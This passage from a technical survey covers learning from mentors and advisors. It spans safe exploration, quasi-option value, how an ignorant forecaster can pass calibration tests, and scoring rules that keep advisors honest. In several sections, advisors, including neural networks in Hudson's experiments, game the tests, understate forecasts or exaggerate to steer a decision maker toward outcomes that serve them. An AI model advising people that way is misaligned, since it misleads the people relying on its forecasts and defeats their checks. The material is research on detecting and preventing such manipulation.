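This can take a very long time when each case takes many numbers to describe. With n numbers, the share of rounds in which the learner asks and the guaranteed limit on its regret per round both fall only as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds. The table ignores constant factors.

| Numbers describing each case | Share of rounds with questions, over a million rounds | Over a trillion rounds |
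|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |

A doctor would need far more than ten numbers to describe a patient. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not ready for practical use, and suggest starting the learner with a set of past cases so that it doesn't have to ask about everything.

The learner also has to judge similarity perfectly, and recognising unfamiliar cases is still a major unsolved problem in machine learning. Two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, would normally carry similar risks. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the two cases are not similar, and a learner that compares only their sizes will act when it should have asked.

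### Learners that can outdo their mentor

Plaut and colleagues' learner is not guaranteed to do better than its mentor, because it learns only from the mentor's answers and not from results. But Kosoy's learner can reach the best possible long-run performance even with a mediocre mentor, as long as the mentor is what Kosoy calls "sane". A sane mentor never takes an action that permanently lowers what the learner can achieve, and in every situation it has at least some small probability of taking the best action.

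The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the mentor behaves. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, because a sane mentor takes only safe actions. If the mentor would never take it under some remaining hypothesis, the learner lets the mentor act instead and removes the hypotheses that the mentor's choice contradicts. It also removes hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

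For a learner that plans about H rounds ahead, total regret grows as H^(3/4) and the number of times it hands over to the mentor grows as H^(1/4). With H at a million, that is about 32,000 units of regret and 32 handovers, ignoring constant factors, which grow steeply with the number of hypotheses. The learner needs so little help partly because the list of hypotheses is finite and the same situations recur. Plaut and colleagues, by contrast, designed their method for worlds where the learner may never see exactly the same situation twice.

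*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) replaces the optimism of Sunehag and Hutter's learner with pessimism. The pessimistic learner collects theories of the world, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those theories.

Suppose the learner gives three theories probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. A new treatment is worth 0.8 under the first theory, 0.6 under the second and nothing under the third, while the standard treatment is worth 0.5 under all three. If β is 0.9, the learner needs to consider only the first two theories, whose probabilities total 95%, and it chooses the new treatment, which is worth at least 0.6 under both. If β is 0.96, it must also consider the third theory, under which the new treatment is worth nothing, so it chooses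 the standard treatment.

Pessimism alone would keep the learner from trying anything new, so the learner sometimes lets a mentor act for it. It does this when it thinks the mentor might get much more reward than its own cautious plan would, or when every plan could turn out worthless. In the long run, the learner does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks the mentor to act falls to zero. It can also do better, as in one example where the mentor chooses with equal probability between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0.5, and the learner eventually takes the better action more than half the time.

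A sufficiently pessimistic learner is also unlikely to be the first to cause any given kind of event, even one its designers never thought of. For any event that has never happened, there is a "doom theory" that matches the true theory until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can favor one theory over the other, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant. If β is high enough, the learner always takes the doom theory into account and avoids the event.

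The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the doom theory's starting probability. If that starting probability is one in a million, β must be at least 99.999999% to keep the chance of failure to 1%. Letting the mentor act at first can help, because it raises the probability of the true theory and of the doom theory with it. The protection can also prevent good events, so such a learner might never be the first to find a cure. Computing the learner's choices is feasible only with very simple sets of theories.

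Cohen, Catt and Hutter's learner, Mentee, also explores only by letting its mentor act, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In a simple simulated environment with a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and several learners that explored for themselves.

All of these learners ask the mentor what to do. In another common arrangement, the mentor watches and steps in when something looks dangerous. This works well only where the mentor can spot the danger in time. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a complicated and dangerous series of actions, even though the mentor would never carry it out.

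### Protection without a mentor

When a bad test costs money but isn't fatal, the learner can limit its total losses by relying on a familiar option. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a company that wants to try new versions of its website, but whose total revenue must never fall more than 10% below what the old version would have earned. The learner uses the old version until it has earned enough to keep revenue above that limit even if a test goes badly, and then tries a new one.

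Suppose the default option is Advisor A, who reliably delivers 0.5 per round, and the learner must always have earned at least 90% of what A would have delivered. The learner must then average at least 0.45 per round, so each round with A adds 0.05 to its surplus. Testing another advisor might deliver nothing, which would reduce the surplus by 0.45, so the learner can run one test after nine rounds with A. Once the learner is confident that another advisor delivers more than 0.45 per round, following that advisor also adds to the surplus.

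A simpler approach is to save up first for all the losses that might follow. If an ordinary learning rule could lose up to 100 units, the learner would have to follow A for 2,000 rounds before its first test. Wu and colleagues' method instead alternates between saving and testing. It follows the advisor with the highest upper limit whenever the budget covers the worst plausible result, and A otherwise. In their analysis, caution adds a fixed amount to the limit on regret under this method, whereas saving up first multiplies that limit.

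One version of the limit keeps expected rewards above a minimum with high probability, but bad luck can still push actual rewards below it. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards actually received, for uses such as health care and investment. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies it to every round separately, so the learner can't use earlier gains to offset a bad test.

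These methods assume that testing advice leaves the default option as good as it was. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a test may instead lead to a situation from which even the default recovers slowly or not at all. For example, a doctor who follows bad advice to operate on an aneurysm can't go back to observing it untouched.

The doctor can, however, put off the operation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the value of waiting when a choice is irreversible, using the development of unspoilt land as their example. Suppose an operation would bring a gain of 10 for 60% of patients and a loss of 12 for the other 40%, for an average gain of 1.2. Waiting a year brings a loss of 1 for every patient. If the doctor learns nothing new in that year, waiting and then operating brings an average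 gain of only 0.2. But if the doctor can tell the two groups apart by then, operating only on the first group brings an average gain of 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.

The chance to learn therefore adds 4.8 to the value of waiting. Economists call this addition quasi-option value. The OECD lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that quasi-option value cannot exceed the value of the information when the choice is all-or-nothing.

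Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. A follow-up scan fits this assumption because it shows how the aneurysm is changing without an operation, but it does not show how an operation would have gone. The doctor might wait for results from other hospitals, but if they are all waiting too, there will be no results to learn from. An advisor who wrongly claims that better evidence is coming can also do harm. In the example, waiting two years for nothing loses more than the 1.2 that the doctor could have expected from operating at once.

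### If the mentor is wrong

The main objection to the mentor methods is that they assume the mentor is reliable, when a mentor is just another advisor. If two would-be mentors disagree about an irreversible action, the learner faces the Heaven or Hell problem again. Following whichever one promises more doesn't help, since believing a single false promise can do permanent harm. Starting with small stakes can limit the harm, but only if the action has a smaller version, and some actions, such as brain surgery, don't.

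Methods differ in how well they protect the learner from a bad mentor. Plaut and colleagues don't require a perfect mentor, because the learner's goal is to do nearly as well as the mentor. But if the mentor has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, it has only a 37% chance of avoiding one over 10,000 rounds, and the learner is guaranteed little better than that. In their 2024 paper, they suggest that if a high-stakes use of AI has no mentor that is almost always safe, it may be better to give up that use.

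The theory also assumes a consistent mentor, so it doesn't cover one who usually follows a good rule but occasionally makes mistakes. If the mentor wrongly operates on one patient, the learner will count similar patients as familiar and may operate on them without asking. It doesn't learn from results, so it can't discover the error that way.

Kosoy's method works even if the mentor rarely picks the best action, as long as the mentor never takes an unsafe one. Suppose the mentor once takes an action that has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, and nothing goes wrong. The learner discards every hypothesis under which a sane mentor would have avoided that action. It may then treat the action as safe and repeat it. Over 20 repetitions, its chance of avoiding disaster is only 12%.

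Cohen and Hutter's learner should hold up better because its protection against causing unprecedented events doesn't depend on the mentor's judgement. The mentor can still cause a disaster when asked, and although the probability of asking falls to zero, Cohen and Hutter set no limit on the total number of questions. Once the mentor has caused some kind of harm, the guarantee no longer covers a repetition, which would not be unprecedented. If the learner survives, it can at least learn from the resulting low reward.

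Conservative bandits need no mentor, but the learner can overrate its default option. Suppose Advisor A, the default, claims to deliver 0.6 but delivers 0.5, and the learner takes the claim as known. The rule still ensures that the learner earns at least 90% of A's actual payoff, but the learner eventually abandons a rival worth 0.55, which looks worse than A. Wu and colleagues also give a version that learns the default's payoff from experience, which would correct the mistake.

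In the mentor models, the mentor only shows the learner what to do and never promises a reward, so it has no forecast to inflate. It can still exaggerate its own reliability to whoever appoints it, and when disasters are rare, a good record is only weak evidence that the claim is true. A mentor with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in each decision has about a 5% chance of making 300 decisions without one, so a flawless record of that length shows with about 95% confidence only that the risk is below 1% per decision. Keeping the total risk over 1,000 decisions to about 1% requires a risk of about 0.001% per decision, and showing that the risk is below that level with the same confidence would take a flawless record of about 300,000 decisions.

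## Can a track record show who is better informed?

A mentor's flawless record over 300 decisions is weak evidence because disasters are rare. A track record can also mislead because an advisor who knows how people will judge it may be able to produce a good one without knowing anything useful. Economists have studied this problem mainly for forecasters, whose predictions can be checked no matter how anyone acts on them. This is easier than learning from bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the outcomes of the actions it takes. In this section, a "test" is a fixed procedure for passing or failing a forecaster, or for choosing between two parties.

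### Passing a test without knowing anything

Suppose a forecaster announces a chance of rain every day and passes a test if the average forecast ends up close to the share of days with rain. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show how someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass. The forecaster starts with 50%, then forecasts 100% whenever the forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than half a day, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the true share, whatever the weather was.

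A stricter test groups days by their forecast. A forecaster is "calibrated" if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, on about 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on. The trick above can fail this test, because every day with a 100% forecast might be dry and every day with a 0% forecast wet. Any forecaster who doesn't randomise can fail too, because an opponent who controls the weather and knows the forecasting rule can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 points.

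Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the coming weather can still be calibrated in the long run by randomising, even when an opponent chooses the weather. The forecaster draws each forecast at random, with probabilities that depend on past forecasts and past weather, and the opponent must choose the day's weather without seeing the draw. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, many journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after the first version.

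Hart's own proof is short.

1. Treat forecasting as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses the weather. Fix the number of days and allow only forecasts that are multiples of 10%, so that each side has a finite number of strategies.
2. Suppose for a moment that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, which may involve chance and may react to earlier forecasts. The forecaster can then work out each day's probability of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%.
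3. Rounding changes a forecast by at most 5 points. Over enough days, luck moves the share of rainy days by no more than about another 5. The forecasts are therefore calibrated to within 10 points.
4. The forecaster thus has a good reply to each strategy the opponent might use. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, it must also have a single randomised strategy that does equally well against all of them.

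The last step is surprising because having a suitable strategy for each case doesn't generally mean that one strategy suits every case. Hart points out that every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. The theorem permits this step in games with finitely many strategies, provided the players can randomise. Hart also shows that N³ days are enough to reduce the expected calibration error to 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of 10 percentage points and a million days for an error of one point.

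The same argument applies to many other tests. Sandroni proved a general version in 2003 for tests that reach a verdict after a fixed number of rounds, and Olszewski and Sandroni extended it to tests with no time limit. Both results cover tests that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is likely to pass, whatever those probabilities are, and whose verdict depends only on the outcomes and forecasts so far. If such a test passes every true expert with a probability of at least 95%, an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass with a probability as close to 95% as they like. For any given weather probabilities, an expert who reports them honestly is again likely to pass, so the minimax theorem again gives one random strategy that is likely to pass whatever the weather.

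*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives a simple example. Suppose a forecaster must state in advance the probability of every possible ten-day sequence of wet and dry days, and passes if it gave the actual sequence a higher probability than some standard model did. There are 1,024 sequences. The forecaster picks one at random, gives it zero probability, and scales up the standard model's probabilities for all the others proportionally. It then passes unless the excluded sequence occurs, so its probability of passing is 1,023/1,024, or 99.9%.

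Requiring forecasters to give a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every possible history, helps only a little. Some tests of complete theories can eventually expose an ignorant forecaster. But Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) prove in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* that such a forecaster can choose any date in advance and be nearly as likely as a true expert to avoid failing the test before then.

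### Ways to expose an ignorant forecaster

These proofs require a test that a true expert can pass whatever the truth is. If the tester already knows something about the truth, it is harder for an ignorant forecaster to pass. Suppose everyone knows that rain falls independently each day with one of two probabilities, 20% or 80%, and the forecaster must say which. After 100 days the answer is obvious, so a forecaster who guessed at random has a 50% chance of failing. With 20 theories that are equally easy to tell apart, a random guess would be right only 5% of the time.

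Pomatto worked out exactly which sets of theories allow such a test. The tester combines the permitted theories into one weighted blend of forecasts, and a forecaster passes by giving the actual outcomes a higher probability than the blend did. Testing works if enough data would almost perfectly distinguish some blend's predictions from those of every theory in the set, and fails otherwise. The condition holds, for example, if the set consists of theories in which tomorrow's chance of rain depends only on today's weather. It fails if the set consists of a standard model and limited variations on it.

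*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) uses a different test for theories of a kind that statisticians commonly use. The expert must name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. A true expert passes, and an ignorant one can't be sure of passing. The drawback of all such restrictions is that the tester rejects any true theory outside the permitted set without testing it.

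Comparing two forecasters avoids that drawback. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) describes a test that identifies which of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, to any desired accuracy and within a fixed time. The test compares how much probability each forecaster gave to the events that occurred. Suppose one forecasts an 80% chance of rain every day, which is correct, and the other forecasts 50%. Each rainy day multiplies the ratio of the first forecaster's probability to the second's by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After 30 days, 24 of them rainy, the first forecaster has given the observed weather about 325 times as much probability as the second. An ignorant forecaster can't pass just by making its forecasts fit the weather, because it has to do as well as a rival who knows the odds.

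Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of experts*, explain that the guarantee also covers cases where the test doesn't identify the informed forecaster. The other one's forecasts must then have been close to correct, so the choice between them hardly matters. They also prove that a test that never picks the wrong forecaster must sometimes be inconclusive, for instance when the two disagree only during the first few days.

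The comparison assumes that one forecaster is informed. If neither is, the winner may just be less ignorant or luckier than the other. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) offers some protection against this by checking calibration separately for each combination of forecasts, such as the days when one forecaster says 70% and the other 40%. A true expert passes this test no matter what the others do, and several ignorant forecasters cannot all manipulate a similar test at once.

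Echenique and Shmaya pursue a more modest goal in *You won't harm me if you fool me*. Their decision maker already has a theory and must decide whether to replace it with a new one, which somebody may have made up. They construct a test that a true theory always passes and that a false theory passes only if adopting it in place of the old one would do no substantial harm. Suppose a doctor believes that 1% of small aneurysms burst within a few years, and a salesman invents a figure of 1.2%. If the doctor would leave a small aneurysm alone at either rate, believing the salesman changes nothing. An invented figure of 20% could lead to needless operations, so the test has to reject it.

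With this test, the decision maker may still believe a fabrication and credit its author with knowledge, but the test keeps their decisions from being much worse than under their old theory. Someone who starts with a poor theory may therefore still decide poorly. Such a test can also be too strict when many people with different starting theories each apply it. Echenique and Shmaya found that together they may reject most new theories, including true ones, although well-chosen versions of the test avoid this.

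### Two parties and one visible outcome

All of these methods compare predictions with outcomes that everyone sees. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a harder case, in which two parties choose actions but make no predictions, and nobody sees what would have happened under the action not taken. The main example is a government that acts and an opposition that says what it would have done instead. The learner's role is split between a decision maker, who acts, and an outside observer, such as a voter, who decides whom to trust.

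In each round, the decision maker and the advisor receive private information about the actions' payoffs. The decision maker takes an action and the advisor recommends one. The observer sees both choices but only the payoff of the action taken, so it can check the recommendation only if the two choices match. One party is better informed, meaning that it knows everything the other knows and enough more to make better decisions on average. The observer has to find out which one.

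If both parties simply act on their best information, no amount of data may be enough to show which one is better informed. In Babichenko's example, a safe action always pays 2 and a risky action pays either 1 or 3, so the risky action is better when its chance of paying 3 is above 50%. Rounds come in three equally common kinds. The last two columns give the chance, as known to the better-informed party, that the risky action pays 3.

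| What the observer sees | If the advisor is better informed | If the decision maker is better informed |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose safe; payoff 2 | 0% | 40% |
| Decision maker chooses safe, advisor risky; payoff 2 | 80% | 40% |
| Both choose risky; payoff 3 in 80% of cases | 80% | 80% |

The observer sees the same data whether the advisor or the decision maker is better informed. If the advisor is better informed, the decision maker cannot tell the first two kinds of round apart, so it acts on their average chance of 40% and plays safe in both. If the decision maker is better informed, the advisor cannot tell the last two kinds apart, so it acts on their average chance of 60% and recommends the risky action in both.

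The two situations differ only in what the risky action would have yielded in the rounds where the decision maker played safe, which the observer never sees. In the second kind of round, following the advisor would have gained 0.6 on average in one situation and lost 0.2 on average in the other. The greedy learner described earlier could have corrected its mistake by testing advisor B again, but this observer can't correct a mistake because the decision maker never takes the risky action in the rounds where the situations differ.

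### A score that works when both choose at once

Surprisingly, the observer can succeed if both parties try to win its trust. Babichenko assumes that each cares only about being chosen, and that they choose at the same moment, so neither can react to the other. The observer then scores each round as follows:

- score = u, if the two choices match;
- score = −u/(n − 1), if they differ.

Here u is the payoff of the action taken, which is always positive, and n is the number of actions. The observer trusts the decision maker if the long-run average score is zero or more, and the advisor if it is below zero. The decision maker therefore tries to match the advisor's choice, and the advisor tries to avoid a match.

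Suppose that in every round one of two actions is worth 3 and the other is worth 1, and each is equally likely to be the good one. If only the advisor knows which is which, it recommends the bad action. The decision maker can do no better than choose at random. Half the time it takes the good action, which doesn't match the recommendation, and scores −3. The other half it takes the bad action, which matches, and scores +1. The average is −1, so the observer correctly trusts the advisor.

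Now suppose only the decision maker knows which action is good. It takes the good action a quarter of the time and the bad one three-quarters of the time. The average score is 1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0 if the advisor recommends the good action, and 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = 0 if the advisor recommends the bad one. A score of zero is enough for the decision maker to win.

In general, the decision maker can guarantee zero only by taking each action with a probability inversely proportional to its expected payoff, so the right probabilities depend on which action is better. If different actions are better in two situations that the decision maker cannot tell apart, the decision maker must use the wrong probabilities in at least one, and a better-informed advisor can exploit the error. The method works for any number of actions, even if the available actions and their payoffs change from round to round.

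When the number of rounds T is finite, the observer trusts the decision maker if the total score is at least −T^(3/4), a threshold set below zero to allow for bad luck. Over 10,000 rounds, the threshold is −1,000. In the example, the total would be about −10,000 if the advisor were better informed, but usually within a few hundred of zero if the decision maker were.

The method depends on both parties playing this game well. If they were honest instead, as in the example with the safe and risky actions, the score would average about +0.87 regardless of who was better informed. The observer would then always trust the decision maker, only because the two parties usually agree.

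### What the observer gives up

The observer learns who knows more, but the parties win by misusing their knowledge. In the example, the better-informed advisor recommends the worse action every time. The better-informed decision maker takes the worse action three-quarters of the time and earns 1.5 per round instead of 3. The loss grows with the stakes. If everyone knows that one action pays 9 and the other 1, the decision maker takes the better one only 10% of the time and averages 1.8.

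Babichenko defines a scoring test as any method that gives each round a number based on the two choices and the payoff, then uses the average. Babichenko proves that with two actions, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed party and secure more than half of the best achievable payoff in every environment. A decision maker could secure half by tossing a coin.

The proof starts from the fact that the decision maker must mix its actions. If a single action were always best for its score, it would keep taking that action even after a slight change in the facts made the other action better, and its behaviour would reveal nothing. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1,000, and a risky one gives a billion with probability p and 1 otherwise. The risky action's expected reward is about a million at p = 0.1% and 1 at p = 0. A good decision maker would always take the risky action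 in the first case and the safe action in the second.

Under a scoring test that works, however, the odds of taking the safe action over the risky one change linearly with p, and they cannot be negative, even at p = 100%. They can therefore fall by at most 0.1% of their starting value between p = 0 and p = 0.1%. If the decision maker takes the risky action at least half the time when it is worth a million, it must also take it almost half the time when it is worth 1. So in at least one of these cases, it gets only about half of what it could have.

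The observer can avoid most of this loss by testing rarely. Babichenko suggests applying the score only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which is 100 of the first 10,000 rounds. In the other rounds, the observer gives the decision maker a slightly better chance of being chosen when results are good. The share of bad decisions then shrinks towards zero, and the observer can still identify the better-informed party with a probability as close to 1 as desired. This is tolerable when a bad decision costs a little money, but 100 rounds in which a brain surgeon has a reason to choose badly are far too many.

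### When one party responds to the other

The matching score is useless when one side sees the other's choice before making its own. A doctor usually reads a recommendation before deciding, so the doctor can always match it. An opposition usually waits for the government to act, and can then always recommend something else.

Babichenko proves that no other scoring test works in general either, whichever party goes first. For a test to succeed, one party's expected score would have to cross zero exactly where one action becomes better than the other. That point depends on the payoffs of both actions, but the observer sees only one payoff per round.

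There is an exception when one action is safe, with a known payoff c, and the advisor speaks first. The observer then needs to learn about only one uncertain payoff, u, and can use the following score.

| Decision maker's action | Advisor's recommendation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Either | 0 |
| Risky | Safe | u − c |
| Risky | Risky | c − u |

The observer trusts the decision maker if the average score is above zero, and otherwise trusts the advisor. A better-informed advisor can recommend the better action every time, so the decision maker cannot score above zero on average. A better-informed decision maker takes the risky action only when it knows the advice is wrong, which brings a positive score, and takes the safe action otherwise.

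This test also distorts decisions. Whenever the advisor recommends the risky action, a better-informed decision maker makes the worse choice. If the recommendation is wrong, they take the risky action to expose the mistake, and if it is right, they choose the safe action to avoid proving the advisor right.

If the decision maker goes first, the exception disappears. An ignorant decision maker can choose the safe action in every round, and then an advisor who knows that the risky action was better has no result to prove it. For this order of play, Babichenko also rules out a much wider class of tests than scoring tests, if the decision maker must make the best decisions throughout.

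### Asking for more than a choice

These negative results assume that the parties reveal only their choices. Babichenko suggests that the observer also ask both parties to forecast the chosen action's payoff, and trust whoever has the smaller average squared error. An advisor who doesn't yet know the decision would give a forecast for each action. The observer could then judge an advisor even if the decision maker never follows the advice, whereas the auction described earlier can check an advisor's promise only when the decision maker follows the recommendation.

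Forecasts of the chosen action can still fail to show who is better informed. In the example with safe and risky actions, both parties would correctly forecast 2 whenever the decision maker played safe. An advisor who understood how the decision maker chooses would also forecast 2.6 for the risky action, whoever was better informed, because the decision maker takes it only when the chance of a 3 is 80%. The forecasts would be identical, so the observer would learn nothing unless the decision maker sometimes took the risky action when it looked worse.

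The other remedy is to let the parties take turns deciding and compare their average payoffs. Each then has a reason to make the best decisions it can, and the observer sees the results of both parties' judgement. The comparison is fair only if neither party gets the easier cases. The observer can arrange this by drawing lots for each turn, as researchers do in a randomised trial.

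## Rewarding advisors so that they do not overclaim

Babichenko's suggestion of comparing the parties' forecasts works only if they report what they believe. A learner can give advisors a reason to do so by paying for accuracy. Suppose an action pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so that an advisor's promise is a forecast of the chance of success. The learner charges the advisor a fine equal to the squared error of the forecast, as in the Brier score. An advisor who believes the chance is p and reports r expects a fine of

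p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The second part disappears only when r equals p, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. A payment formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The first part comes from chance, and no forecast can reduce it. It is 0.25 for an action that succeeds half the time and 0.09 for one that succeeds 10% of the time. This difference does no harm when the forecaster has no influence over events, but an advisor whose forecast decides the action can choose which of the two fines to face.

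### When the forecast decides the action

Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.1, and the advisor knows both figures. The learner takes whichever action the advisor rates higher and sees only that action's result.

| Advisor's report | Action taken | Expected fine | Learner's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 10% (honest) | A | 0.25 | 50% |
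| A 5%, B 10% | B | 0.09 | 10% |

The advisor steers the learner to B, the worse but more predictable action, by understating A. The learner cannot detect this from its data, because B succeeds in about 10% of rounds, as the advisor said, and the learner never takes A.

Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves the problem when the learner always takes the action with the highest forecast. A rule is symmetric if swapping success and failure leaves the payments unchanged, so correct forecasts of 10% and 90% earn the same amount on average. Under any strictly proper rule, the mean of those two amounts is higher than what a correct forecast of 50% earns on average. Since the two amounts are equal under a symmetric rule, each is higher, and the advisor prefers B to A.

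Othman and Sandholm also constructed an asymmetric rule that works. In 2020, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a simpler way to break the symmetry. The learner lets the advisor choose the action and pays it a share of the resulting reward. With a 10% share, the advisor expects 0.05 from A and 0.01 from B, so it picks A. But the learner must then be able to put a value on every outcome, which is hard when the outcomes are as varied as the effects of brain surgery.

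The same flaw leads to overclaiming in a decision market, where advisors take turns revising a shared forecast for each action. After the learner acts, each advisor is paid for any accuracy its revision added, or pays for any accuracy it lost. Suppose the market correctly puts A at 50% but puts B at 10%, and one advisor knows that B's true chance is 40%. If the advisor corrects B to 40%, the learner still takes A, and the advisor earns nothing. If it claims 51% for B, the learner takes B. The squared distance between B's forecast and its true chance falls from 0.09 to about 0.012, so the advisor earns about 0.078. Othman and Sandholm proved that when the learner takes the top-rated action, every decision market has situations in which an advisor can profit by exaggerating.

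### Giving every action some chance

In 2011, Chen, Kash and colleagues found a fix in which the learner gives every action some chance of selection, then divides the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) gives the formula, which uses the same inverse weighting as EXP4's credits.

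Suppose the learner takes the higher-rated action with probability 95% and the other with probability 5%. An honest advisor expects a total fine of

0.95 × (0.25/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.09/0.05) = 0.34.

The probabilities cancel, so the advisor gains nothing by changing them. Understating A at 5% adds 0.45², or about 0.20, to its expected fine. In the decision market, the advisor who corrects B honestly now earns 0.09 on average, compared with 0.078 for exaggerating.

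The learner has to take B in 5% of rounds even though it estimates that A is better, which lowers its success rate by 2 percentage points. It can take B less often, but the fines then become as erratic as EXP4's credits for rarely chosen actions. Some actions, such as unnecessary surgery, are too dangerous to take at random even once in a thousand rounds to keep an advisor honest.

The learner also has a motive to cheat, because once it has heard honest forecasts, it does better by skipping the lottery and taking the best action. But an advisor who expects this no longer has a reason to be honest. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies this conflict, in which the decision rule that maximises the learner's own welfare destroys the advisor's incentive for honesty.

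Wang and Pfeiffer simulated a decision market with software agents that learned from their payments. The learner had to pick one of two urns, hoping for the "red" type, and each agent privately saw some balls drawn from the urns. When the learner chose at random and used the corrected scores, the agents quickly learned to report accurately. When it always took the top-rated urn, they learned to manipulate it, but its decisions were often still surprisingly good.

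### Advisors with a stake in the decision

So far we have assumed that the advisor cares only about its score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a mayor choosing between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall. The mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but the forecaster is related to the owner of the hall.

Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is 50% or more and pays the forecaster 1 minus the squared error. The forecaster values a booking for the hall at 0.2 and believes the chance of rain is 30%. An honest forecast earns an expected payment of 0.79. A forecast of 50% earns only 0.75 but also secures the booking, for a total of 0.95.

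Boutilier proposes offsetting the advisor's stake in the decision. If the mayor pays an extra 0.2 whenever the ceremony takes place in the park, an honest forecast is worth 0.99 to the advisor and the false one is still worth 0.95. In general, the payment and the advisor's own benefit from the decision must add up to a proper scoring rule.

The mayor needs to know the size of the stake. If it is really 0.25, the forecaster still gains 0.05 by getting the hall booked, and will lie whenever the true chance of rain is between about 28% and 50%. Boutilier derives limits on such lies and on the harm they do. The mayor can narrow the range by raising the fine for errors. If the fine is ten times as large, the forecaster lies only between about 43% and 50%, where the two venues are almost equally good, so a wrong choice does little damage. The mayor can save money by imposing the steeper fine only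 for forecasts near the 50% threshold.

Compensation can offset an advisor's stake in the decision, but it doesn't reveal the outcomes of actions not taken. The mayor learns whether it rained wherever the ceremony was held, whereas a doctor has only bandit feedback, meaning that she sees only the outcome of the treatment she chose. A hospital that offset a surgeon's fee for operating would therefore still have to correct for the surgeon's preference for actions with predictable outcomes.

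### Setting advisors against each other

With two or more advisors, the learner can always take the best action and still get honest forecasts for it. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) scores each advisor by how much more accurate it was than its rivals about the action taken, so the scores add up to zero. An advisor gains nothing by steering the learner to a more predictable action, because that makes everyone's forecasts more accurate and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

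Suppose two advisors both know that action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 10%. The learner believes the higher forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best. If advisor 2 is honest, advisor 1's options include the following.

| Advisor 1's report | Action taken | Advisor 1's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 10% (honest) | A | 0 |
| A 5%, B 10% | A | −0.20 |
| A 50%, B 60% | B | −0.25 |

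One advisor can no longer stop the learner from taking A by understating it, and overclaiming B leads to a test in which the honest rival does better. If both advisors understate A, the learner takes B and they each score zero. But either could report 50% for A, get the learner to take it, and gain 0.20 while the other loses, so an agreement to mislead the learner is unstable.

Hudson also proved that a symmetric scoring rule can achieve this only if it is zero-sum. Honesty is therefore unlikely to arise by accident when several AI systems make forecasts for someone who acts on them. Advisors have less reason to be honest about actions the learner doesn't take, because nobody scores those forecasts. To get honest forecasts for more actions, the learner can choose at random among several. Unlike in Chen and Kash's method, it can leave out any action it considers unacceptable.

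Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks that made forecasts for a simulated learner with eight possible actions. Networks trained only for accuracy on the chosen action learned to steer the learner towards predictable actions. Their forecasts for the other actions worsened, and the learner's rewards stopped improving. Zero-sum training prevented this. It also corrected networks that had already learned to steer the learner, and did so faster than training in which forecasts had no influence on the action.

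The theory assumes that all advisors know the same facts. If they don't, an advisor can win by overclaiming. In the decision market example, suppose both advisors know that A's chance is 50%, but only advisor 1 knows that B's is 40%, while advisor 2 believes it is 10%. If both are honest, the learner takes A and the advisors tie. If advisor 1 claims 51% for B, the learner takes B and advisor 1 wins by 0.078 on average. Each advisor therefore has a reason to steer the learner toward actions it understands better than its rivals do. The method still worked in Hudson's experiments with forecasts from randomly altered copies of one network, but those forecasts differed only slightly. Advisors with separate sources of information could differ much more.

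### Scoring recommendations

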